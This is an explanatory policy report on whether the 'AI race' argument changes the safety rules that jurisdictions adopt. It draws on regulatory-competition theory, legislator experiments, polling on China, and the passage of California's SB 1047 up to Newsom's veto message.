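# Does framing AI as a race among jurisdictions change which safety rules they adopt?

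## The race argument and what three theories predict

The race argument is the claim that a jurisdiction will lose companies, investment or power to rivals if its rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are stricter than theirs. (A jurisdiction is any body that makes its own law, such as a US state, a country or the European Union.) Companies that build or use AI work in many jurisdictions at once, and when a state or country proposes strict rules, someone usually warns that business will go where the rules are lighter. Legislators have heard this argument in American state capitals, in Brussels and in Asia, but it is harder to say whether it changed the rules they adopted.

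Whether the race argument changes which safety rules jurisdictions adopt is a separate question from whether the argument is common or true. A legislature can agree with the argument and still pass the bill. It can also weaken the bill for reasons unrelated to rival jurisdictions, even if its members keep talking about them.

In a typical example from 2025, the Texas senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many similar statements from officials and companies. In that statement, Cruz named a rival and a kind of rule that would supposedly let that rival win, but not how likely the loss is or how large it would be. Most of the disagreement is about those two quantities.

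Scholars argued about competition between jurisdictions long before AI. Some expect it to weaken rules, and others expect it to tighten them. It may also matter little, with domestic politics deciding the rules instead.

### Delaware and the race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions weaken their rules one after another because each fears losing business to laxer ones. Much of the phrase's popularity comes from a 1970s debate about American company law. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that choice determines only which state's law governs disputes between its directors and shareholders. States earn taxes and fees from incorporations, and Delaware attracted most of the large companies.

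William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that competition among states for incorporations was bad for shareholders. Managers choose the state, he reasoned, so states compete to please managers. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state protected them poorly. Managers who need capital would therefore choose states that protect shareholders well, and competition would raise standards.

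Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, thinks this debate missed the main source of pressure on Delaware, which is Washington. When an issue in company law is big enough, the federal government takes it over or threatens to, and people in Delaware know it. This matters for AI as well, because Congress can pass a law that overrides state law on the same subject (preemption). A state that softens its AI bill may be responding to pressure from Washington rather than competition from Texas.

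Delaware is also close to an ideal case for a race, because a company can leave by filing papers, without moving any factories. Since 2024, several large companies have moved their legal homes to Texas or Nevada, after Delaware court rulings that exposed directors to more shareholder lawsuits.

### California, Brussels and stricter rules

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how rules can instead become stricter. After California set strict limits on car exhaust, other states tightened theirs to match. Vogel called this the California effect, in which stricter rules spread from a large market to others because firms that already comply accept or ask for the same rules elsewhere.

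*Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa 2013) describes how strict standards can spread through trade. When a big market adopts a strict standard, carmakers abroad that want to keep selling there invest in the technology to meet it, in this case catalytic converters. Running two production lines costs more than running one, so they fit converters to all their cars. That leaves them at a disadvantage at home, where rivals still sell cheaper and dirtier cars, so they lobby their own government to impose the strict standard on everyone. Saikawa adds a second route, in which firms lobby because a competitor for the same export market already meets the standard and they don't want to look less advanced.

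In 1970 the United States proposed to cut car exhaust emissions by 90 percent. By 1976 only the United States and Japan had adopted standards at roughly that level. By 2000, 46 countries had done so, and by 2009, 67 had, including 36 developing countries. China adopted the European version of the standards in 2000. According to Saikawa's interviews there, firms that already had the technology lobbied for the rule, while other domestic firms strongly opposed it.

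*Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) suggests that the California effect does not extend very far beyond cars. It examines the overall pollution abatement costs of US states' rules from 1977 to 1994 and finds "at best a minor role for California". One likely reason is that much of this spending happens inside factories. A car has to meet California's standard to be sold there, but a strict rule on a Californian chemical plant gives a plant in Ohio no reason to change. The introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a later volume of essays on Vogel's question, reports that the essays find movement toward stricter standards but also find that countries' rules continue to diverge.

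Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, made a related argument about the European Union. The Brussels effect is the same process with the EU as the large market. It has two parts that are easy to confuse. In the de facto part, firms apply EU rules everywhere because one set of practices is cheaper than several. Apple, for example, moved its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them in Europe. In the de jure part, foreign governments pass EU-style laws. An article in the Revue Européenne du Droit links the two through lobbying by local companies, as in Vogel's account. A review of Bradford's book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes American tech firms making that switch over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, first worrying about its costs and then citing it when they lobbied Congress.

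Only the de jure Brussels effect changes the rules that governments adopt. Firms can follow EU law in forty countries without any of those countries amending a statute. Compliance also doesn't show that a firm approves of the rules, and Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, criticise Bradford for reading it that way. They point out that Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and received a €1.2 billion GDPR fine in 2023, so it had reasons to comply other than approval of European values.

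Diffusion means that one jurisdiction adopts a policy partly because another did. Saikawa lists three causes of it besides competition: pressure from international bodies, the wish to look like a respectable country, and learning from what worked elsewhere. So shared wording in two AI laws is decent evidence of diffusion, but it is evidence of a California effect only if the firms that already complied with the first law accepted or wanted the second.

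Domestic politics may decide instead. A government may tighten its AI rules after a scandal, or loosen them because a powerful local industry dislikes the cost, and it would have done so even if no other jurisdiction existed. The car case shows how hard it is to separate this explanation from the effect of foreign markets. Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, proposed that Europe adopt the American standards. France vetoed the plan, and Europe wrote milder standards of its own. Domestic industry got its way, but the episode also fits Vogel's theory, since French carmakers sold few cars in the United States and had little business there to protect. The California effect also works through domestic lobbying, but a foreign market gives the lobbyists their motive.

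### What the argument has to move

A small calculation shows where the race argument gets its grip. Take a government that is considering one rule. Let p be the chance, as the government sees it, that business leaves because of the rule. Let L be the loss if business does leave, and S the value the government places on having the rule, in the same units. The government relaxes the rule if

p × L > S.

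Suppose L is 100 and S is 5. If the government puts p, the chance that companies leave, at 2 percent, the expected loss is 2 and it keeps the rule. If it puts p at 10 percent, the expected loss is 10 and it drops the rule, even though it thinks companies have a 90 percent chance of staying. The tipping point is S divided by L, or 5 percent, so the government can drop the rule even if nobody shows that companies will probably leave.

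The race argument works by raising p or L. If p stays at 2 percent, L would have to exceed 250 to justify rejecting the rule. The national-security version, which is about China, raises L. If a country's power is at risk rather than an office park, someone might put L at 10,000, and then any p above 0.05 percent is enough. No one can show that a chance is below one in two thousand, so this kind of argument is very hard to answer with evidence.

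Governments can also trim a rule instead of dropping it. Say the whole law brings a 4 percent chance of departure. The expected loss is then 4, less than the S of 5, so the law survives. Now suppose one clause, such as a heavy penalty, accounts for half of that chance but only 1 of the 5 points of value. Cutting it reduces the expected loss by 2 and the value by 1, so the government passes the law without it. If the race argument has effects, many of them should therefore show up as changes in stringency, meaning how much a law demands, judged by its duties, the firms it covers, its penalties and its start date. Looking only at which bills pass would miss them.

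The formula is crude because it treats a government as one person, when in practice the people who would lose jobs and the people the rule protects are different groups with different amounts of influence. But p correctly includes only the departures that the rule causes, a distinction the public debate often blurs. For example, p excludes a company that would have left anyway for cheaper electricity.

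For AI rules, p is usually not large, because the rules tend to apply where a system is sold rather than where the company is based. Delaware's company law follows the place of incorporation, so a company can escape it by incorporating elsewhere. The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, applies to a provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. A company that moved its headquarters from Paris to Austin would still be covered unless it stopped selling in the EU and gave up the revenue.

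Physically relocating a firm is also expensive. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, notes that firms that put AI into physical products depend on factories, other AI firms depend on huge energy infrastructure for their data, and staff need visas in countries where public opinion is turning against immigration.

Some firms do withdraw from a market. Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their newest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give both examples. In such cases residents get a product late or never, but the jobs and the tax base stay roughly where they were, so this is not the loss that people making the race argument usually warn about. Some rules do depend on where a firm builds, such as those on building permits and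 power supply for data centres. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, it gave energy as the reason.

The same talk of a race can also raise S. If customers prefer AI they trust, and rules produce trust, a rule brings in business. The European Commission has presented its ethical approach as a competitive advantage, and Smuha cites a survey by the Capgemini Research Institute in which consumers were more loyal to companies whose AI they saw as ethical and more willing to spend money with them. If trust adds 6 points to the S of 5, the rule survives even at p = 10 percent. But people may not buy what they tell a survey they prefer. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation raised this doubt in the title of a 2019 article, which said that consumers do not want to buy an "ethical" smart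 toaster.

### Three accounts of the race in AI

Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argued that the race to develop AI was setting off a second race, to regulate it. When country A adopts requirements for AI systems, its own companies learn to meet them. Companies in country B that sell to A must meet them too, which adds a cost that purely domestic firms in B do not have, so they lobby B's government for similar rules. B eventually follows A's lead, and its remaining companies have to catch up with A's, which absorbed the cost years earlier. A therefore benefits from regulating first, provided that its market is large and open to foreign trade. Smuha saw the GDPR as the model that governments had in mind. Countries were already competing in international standards bodies as well, where China and the United States had fought over who would lead the committee on AI.

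Smuha was much less sure about textbook competition, in which governments try out different rules and the best ones win. It requires governments that are free to set their own rules, good information about how each regime performs, the ability to change course quickly, easy movement between regimes, and few harms that spill over borders. In 2021, AI clearly met the first condition, but its record on the others was poor or mixed. Smuha called it "doubtful" that the conditions were present and said empirical evidence was lacking.

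The lobbying step in this account looks the weakest. Exporters in B want the same rules in both jurisdictions, so they can ask B to raise its rules or ask A to lower its own, which would spare them the cost altogether. Carmakers had already paid to develop the converters, so they had much less to gain from undoing the standard. But much of the burden of an AI law recurs every year, in documentation, audits and reports, so a firm that gets such a duty repealed saves money from then on. Smuha was also writing when nearly everything under discussion was voluntary, and later noted on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) that soft-law initiatives had driven the early race and that the stakes had since changed significantly.

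Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include firms' resistance in their model, published in full as *AI regulation* (2025), which treats rule-making as a sequential game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either steps up enforcement, for instance by reaching firms outside its territory, or tolerates the evasion. Companies can also leave the market. A country can therefore end up with no rules, rules that firms obey, rules that some firms evade, or rules and fewer products. In the calculation above, evasion lowers S because a rule protects fewer people when some firms ignore it.

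Lancieri and colleagues then consider how countries and companies act strategically towards one another. Companies play jurisdictions off against each other, and governments use rules to attract investment. The global result can be a patchwork of local regimes that coexist without much trouble, harmonised rules, one power's rules applied everywhere (the Brussels effect), or separate national AI markets. Lancieri and colleagues expect something near the last, which they call strategic fragmentation. Countries would insist on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where it benefits them. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI is too closely tied to geopolitics and industrial policy.

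The model can fit nearly any outcome because it has a category for each one, and the summary doesn't specify at what strictness or market size firms switch from complying to leaving. The forecast relies instead on two events of early 2025: President Trump's order rescinding several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, and a budget bill provision that would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years. The order is evidence that a large jurisdiction moved in its industry's favor, but Congress never enacted the ten-year ban.

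Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, challenges the race argument itself. Abiri calls its strongest form the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety oversight until it has won the AI race. That belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and winning the race adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away. These premises match the terms of the calculation fairly well. L is small if the lead is short-lived, p is small if oversight barely slows anyone, and S is larger than supporters of the race argument assume if oversight itself prevents cyberattacks or bioweapons.

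Most of the data concern the American lead over China. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 percent, although the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and, in 2024, more than ten times its private AI investment. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 over 2024, but this is weaker evidence because the top scores were by then bunched near the maximum. On whether rules slow firms down, Abiri relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

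Abiri concedes that a short lead might still be worth a lot. If being one year ahead let a country secure its infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence, the trade could be rational. Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2025 that it was critical for breakthrough capabilities to emerge in the United States. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development will care about a lead of months. Abiri answers that rivals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities and that the risks taken on the way are permanent. This argument is about what the lead is for, so measuring the gap on benchmarks cannot settle it.

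None of this shows whether the race argument changes laws. In the calculation, p is what the government believes, so even if Abiri is right on every count and the argument is a bad one, it can still get clauses deleted, as bad arguments often do. Abiri does say that the race frame holds back regulation in Washington and Beijing, but the American evidence is mostly statements from hearings, speeches and company submissions. These show that the argument was widespread, but showing that it changed a legal text requires examining the text itself.

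### Two kinds of AI law and four questions

The race argument applies differently to the two main kinds of AI law. Frontier laws, such as California's SB 53, regulate developers of the most capable AI models and aim to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. High-risk laws regulate AI used in decisions or products that affect people's rights or safety, such as hiring, credit or medical devices. The EU AI Act is mostly known for high-risk rules, though it also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models.

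A frontier law covers a handful of companies. L looks big because each company is worth a great deal to its home state and can plausibly claim to serve the national interest. S is likely to look small because the harm would cross the state's borders. If preventing a catastrophe is worth 50 to the world and a state has a tenth of the people at risk, the state counts only 5. Smuha's condition about harms that spill over borders concerns this gap between the benefit to the world and the benefit the state counts. For both reasons, a frontier law should be easier to weaken by argument.

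A high-risk law applies to employers, banks and hospitals, most of which can't relocate. A hospital in Denver will not move to Wyoming over a paperwork requirement. But there are many of these organizations, and the people who run them vote and complain, so ordinary domestic pressure can narrow the law even when opponents justify the change by talking about a race.

The California effect should also differ between types of rule. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of whether EU rules on AI would spread, treats the cost of making separate products as one factor in whether firms apply a rule everywhere, along with market size, the strictness of the rule, the regulator's capacity and how readily buyers and firms leave. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release has tested it for every country, whereas a firm can easily send a notice to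 rejected job applicants in one state and skip it in the next. Frontier rules therefore seem more likely to spread through firms' own behaviour, and perhaps then through their lobbying.

These expectations could all be wrong, and the way to find out is to put the same questions to each law.

1. Who used the race argument, and when? A warning that came after the text had changed can't have caused the change. It also matters whether the speaker had the power to leave, or to vote.
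2. What changed in the text? This means comparing drafts on duties, firms covered, penalties and start date. A race to the bottom should leave a trail of cuts that follow a rival's cuts. A California effect should leave borrowed provisions that firms already lived with. Sometimes the answer is that nothing changed, and that counts as a finding.
3. Which other causes were present? A bill may shrink because its definitions were unworkable, because an election was close, because Washington threatened to override it, or because the firms it covered disliked the cost and would have disliked it just as much with no rival in sight.
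4. What did the decision-makers give as their reason? Veto messages, signing statements and committee reports are the usual places to look. Politicians pick reasons that sound good, and "we must stay competitive" sounds better than "the hospitals objected". A stated reason deserves more weight when it is awkward for the person giving it.

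## How legislators and voters respond to the race argument

The race argument can change a law only if it persuades legislators or the voters who elect them. Researchers have run a large experiment on legislators, and pollsters have asked voters about China many times. The answers depend heavily on what people heard first and which options they were given.

### Emails to every state legislator

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 U.S. state legislators. The emails invited them to a webinar that December. Each office received one of six versions at random, so differences in the groups' responses should come from the emails or from chance.

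The six versions of the email combined three kinds of content with two frames, technological competition and ethics. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. One story was about the growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

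*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the 2023 paper on the experiment, measures engagement by clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and attendance. Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control and expert information by 28 percent, and the paper treats the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 134 would have engaged with a story.

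Legislators engaged with the ethics frame as much as with the competition frame. Schiff and Schiff, summarising the work on a London School of Economics blog, say this was true regardless of party. The result surprised them because so much official talk about AI treats it as a tool of innovation.

Talk of competition may still influence politicians. In the experiment it drew about as much interest as ethics, but every email used one frame or the other, so the results can't show how much interest either would have drawn compared with an email with no frame. The competition emails also seem to have left out the race argument's further claim that strict rules will cause the loss. In the earlier calculation, news about Chinese competition might raise L, the size of the loss a legislator fears, but it gives no reason to change p, the chance that a rule causes that loss.

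Clicks measure attention, but a legislator who opens a story about China may come away wanting research money, export controls or lighter rules for companies. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021), a study of messages to state legislators about public investment in childcare, found that stories sometimes even reduced support for the investment.

The experiment also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most legislators had little reason to hold a view on AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more than others, which suggests the same emails would get a weaker response today. Full-time legislatures with more staff also engaged more, whatever the email contained.

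### What 129 legislators answered

In December 2021 the two researchers followed up with a survey of the same population. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports replies from 129 offices in 44 states, about 2 percent of the 7,355 invited.

The question closest to the race argument asked legislators whether it was more pressing to ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI research and innovation" or that AI respects human rights and ethical values. The paper gives no percentages for this question, but combines the answers with those to eleven others in a single analysis. In that analysis, legislators differed most along a scale from innovation to ethics and regulation. Party had little to do with where a legislator stood on that scale, though only 91 of the 129 had answered all twelve questions.

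On a related question, the paper reports that 73 percent of legislators chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks "are a major concern" (70 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats). The alternative was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and that the risks "will not be too difficult to address". Legislators could not indicate that they considered the risks serious but cared more about staying ahead of China, so some of the 73 percent might still be persuaded by the race argument when a bill came up.

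65 percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties did differ on the kind of regulation, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans supporting formal government rules. Republicans were also somewhat more likely to say that regulation would stifle innovation, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). When asked whom policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Since companies often make the race argument themselves, trust in companies may affect the argument's influence more than opinions about China do.

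The sample of 129 state legislators is weak. Republicans made up 65 percent of it but 54 percent of all state legislators, and people who answer an emailed survey on AI policy probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight points.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced four early state laws through their hearings and votes, which gives some evidence of what changed legal texts at the time. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The first version required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem and doubted that anyone could certify its absence, so the sponsor settled for transparency, and the legislature unanimously passed the bill without the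 bias requirement. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the algorithms threatened, was one of the bill's main supporters.

The other three laws, in Illinois and Colorado, prompted arguments over discrimination and the burden on businesses. None of the paper's accounts of the four laws mentions rival states. These accounts cover only bills that passed, and the paper is about partisanship, so they might have left out a brief remark about Texas. But the Idaho bill was weakened for local reasons, as the domestic-politics explanation would predict.

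### Telling people about China

Pollsters have raised the race with voters far more directly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an early experiment. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, was then part of the University of Oxford. All the respondents read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

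- The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then gave a view on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

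The article about staying ahead, the closest of the three to the race argument, had no clear effect on either answer. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and the Hawking article changed little. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

The first article might have failed because respondents who read no article had still just read that an arms race was under way, so the comparison group had already seen part of its message. The Musk result needs some caution because it is one of six comparisons (three articles for each of two statements), and an almost identical warning attributed to Hawking had no effect. Neither statement was about domestic rules for AI companies. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but later polls have also found that people readily endorse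 both racing and cooperating.

A 2024 poll found that mentioning China shifted opinion on AI policy. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project linked to the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, first asked whether people preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. Respondents preferred limits by 66 percent to 19. The poll then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose 14 points to 33 percent, and support for limits fell 16 points to 50.

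The project's summary presents this result as useful for persuasion, since the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions", although rapid development is still a minority position according to the same summary. The 14-point shift probably overstates the effect. The same people answered the same question before and after a warning, so some may have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted, and there was no control group to show how many people change their minds without a warning. The summary doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size. A warning about an AI accident might have moved opinion just as far the other way. Still, the direction of the shift is believable, and this is the best evidence among the polls that the race argument can change what some people say they want.

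### Questions with and without a price

Many polls ask only whether leading in AI is important, and most people say it is. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, which RAND funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House about a race for dominance.

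Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) suggests that the public is less keen than RAND's survey indicated. Pew, which is funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important. Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54 to 34 percent), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. Opinion may have changed since RAND's survey, but the two surveys used different answer scales, and someone who would tell Pew "somewhat" could easily give RAND a 6 or a 7.

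Pew also asked who was ahead, and 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, and a third weren't sure. This complicates the usual warning that strict rules will make America lose its lead, since many listeners think China is already ahead. They might conclude that the country has less to lose from strict rules, or that it has to hurry.

Neither survey measured what people would give up for the lead, and a respondent could rate both American leadership and strict safety rules at the top of the scale. Polls that list several goals side by side come a little closer to measuring this trade-off. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports its September survey in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human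 control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about half rated promoting innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer gave competing with China that rating.

An earlier poll produced the same order, with guardrails on AI and copyright protection more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Semafor). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, paid for the poll. Its members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so the result needs support from a pollster without that stake, such as AP-NORC.

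Support for strict AI rules is hardest to win when a poll question states what the country might lose by adopting them. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 by Change Research, a polling company, wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Most people in the 2025 survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China down. The company published both polls itself and names no outside sponsor.

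The April question almost sets p to 1 in the calculation from the previous section, because voters had to suppose that adopting the rules could well mean losing the lead. Most said the rules were still worth having, which means they put S above L. If they meant it, the race argument would not persuade them even if all its predictions were true. But respondents don't actually lose a lead by giving it up in a survey, and some probably didn't believe the premise.

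*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), published in September, summarises a poll that Politico paid for. In the poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially inclined to prioritise keeping the lead.

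In a poll that Fox News commissioned in December 2025, about 1,000 registered voters chose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development.

Only two in ten respondents to the Fox question chose the fast option, even though the question included the best argument for it. But the question mentioned no drawback to the careful option, and few people oppose being careful. Support for caution seems to shrink as the stated drawbacks grow. About 80 percent supported caution when the question named no drawback, and a majority did when stricter rules might mean losing the lead, but opinion was split when caution meant slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Different firms asked these questions months apart, so some of the pattern may come from their samples or from events in between. Either way, a politician could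 cite a respectable poll for almost any position on AI and China.

### Between an opinion and a statute

The evidence suggests that talk of competition gets legislators' attention about as well as talk of ethics does, and that a warning about China can move some voters towards faster development. That warning hasn't produced a majority for speed in any of these polls. The polls' questions about rivals all concerned China or the rest of the world. None asked Californians whether their state should relax a law to stop companies from moving to Texas, although state legislators often hear warnings that companies will leave.

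Public opinion also constrains legislators only loosely. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, found that only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 percent would let them do so indefinitely. The institute has an interest in these results, but a ban would be a minority view even if its true support were twice as high. Members of Congress have still kept proposing one. The race argument may persuade legislators even if it doesn't win over the public.

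An experiment on legislators' decisions would be more informative than one on their clicks, and the political scientist Adam Zelizer has run one on other subjects. Zelizer describes it in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. While working for a caucus in an unnamed Southern state legislature, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills picked at random. Zelizer could then compare the positions legislators took in roughly 300 pairs of legislator and bill with a briefing and 900 without.

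Someone could do the same with the race argument and a set of AI bills. This would show whether the argument changes votes, which the 2021 emails could not, but it would miss the cuts that sponsors make before a vote to keep a bill alive. Researchers can look for those cuts by comparing the texts of state AI bills, though they can't assign the argument at random.

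## California's vetoed safety bill and the narrower law that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter frontier AI law also written by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. In the weeks before the veto, investors, companies and members of Congress warned that SB 1047 would push AI developers out of California or help China. If the race argument has weakened any American frontier AI law, California's is the most likely case.

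### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill used this term for mass-casualty weapons, or cyberattacks and crimes by the model that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

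From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access. The state attorney general could have sued for damages and penalties.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, argued that the largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul that they would do this kind of safety testing. If so, most of the new burden came from the audits, the liability and the state's power to enforce the promises.

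### The warnings of August 2024

Most of the warnings came within a month:

- August 2: Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote that the bill "threatens to be another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California". The firm pointed to Tesla's move to Texas and raised the risk of losing developers to other states and to China.
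- August 6: the venture capital industry's trade association, in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), told a committee chair that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI".
- August 7: Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of the San Francisco Bay Area in Congress, saw "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or not release models in California. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published the letter.
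- August 21: OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, partly to keep America's advantage over China.
- August 30: two technology trade groups, in SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), told Newsom that the bill would "hurt the California economy, and weaken U.S. national security".

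Of these writers, only OpenAI built frontier models, and it predicted that engineers would leave California but did not say that the company would. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union to support their predictions, but that decision denied Europeans a product and did not drive the industry out.

Wiener replied to Lofgren that people had predicted an exodus over California's privacy law too, and that such predictions "have consistently proven false". He added that the bill's duties depended on doing business in California, so a company could not escape them by moving. Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could escape by moving, because nothing in the text tied the duties to California and a state can't regulate conduct outside its borders. The bill's definition of a developer mentions no location, and a court might have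 had to settle the question. The chance that business leaves because of the rule (p in the earlier calculation) was tiny if Wiener was right and a good deal larger if Andreessen Horowitz was.

Many opponents also objected to the bill's design, for reasons unrelated to competition with other jurisdictions. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) feared the bill would harm open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, wrote on August 15 that methods for managing AI risks were "still in their infancy", as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports. OpenAI's letter, unusually, made almost no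 such objections. Wiener said that it "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Wiener amended the bill in August, and the changes match the complaints about its design. On August 2 Andreessen Horowitz objected that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, that the bill covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) whatever it cost, and that a court could order a developer to delete a model. The version that passed on August 28 and 29 had no perjury clause, covered fine-tuning only above $10 million, and no longer listed deletion among the remedies. It kept the provisions on shutdown, audits and large penalties. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of opponents acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted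 amendments "in good faith" but still called for a veto.

The legislature had received nearly all the warnings about departures by then, and it passed the bill anyway. Opponents then had to persuade only the governor.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

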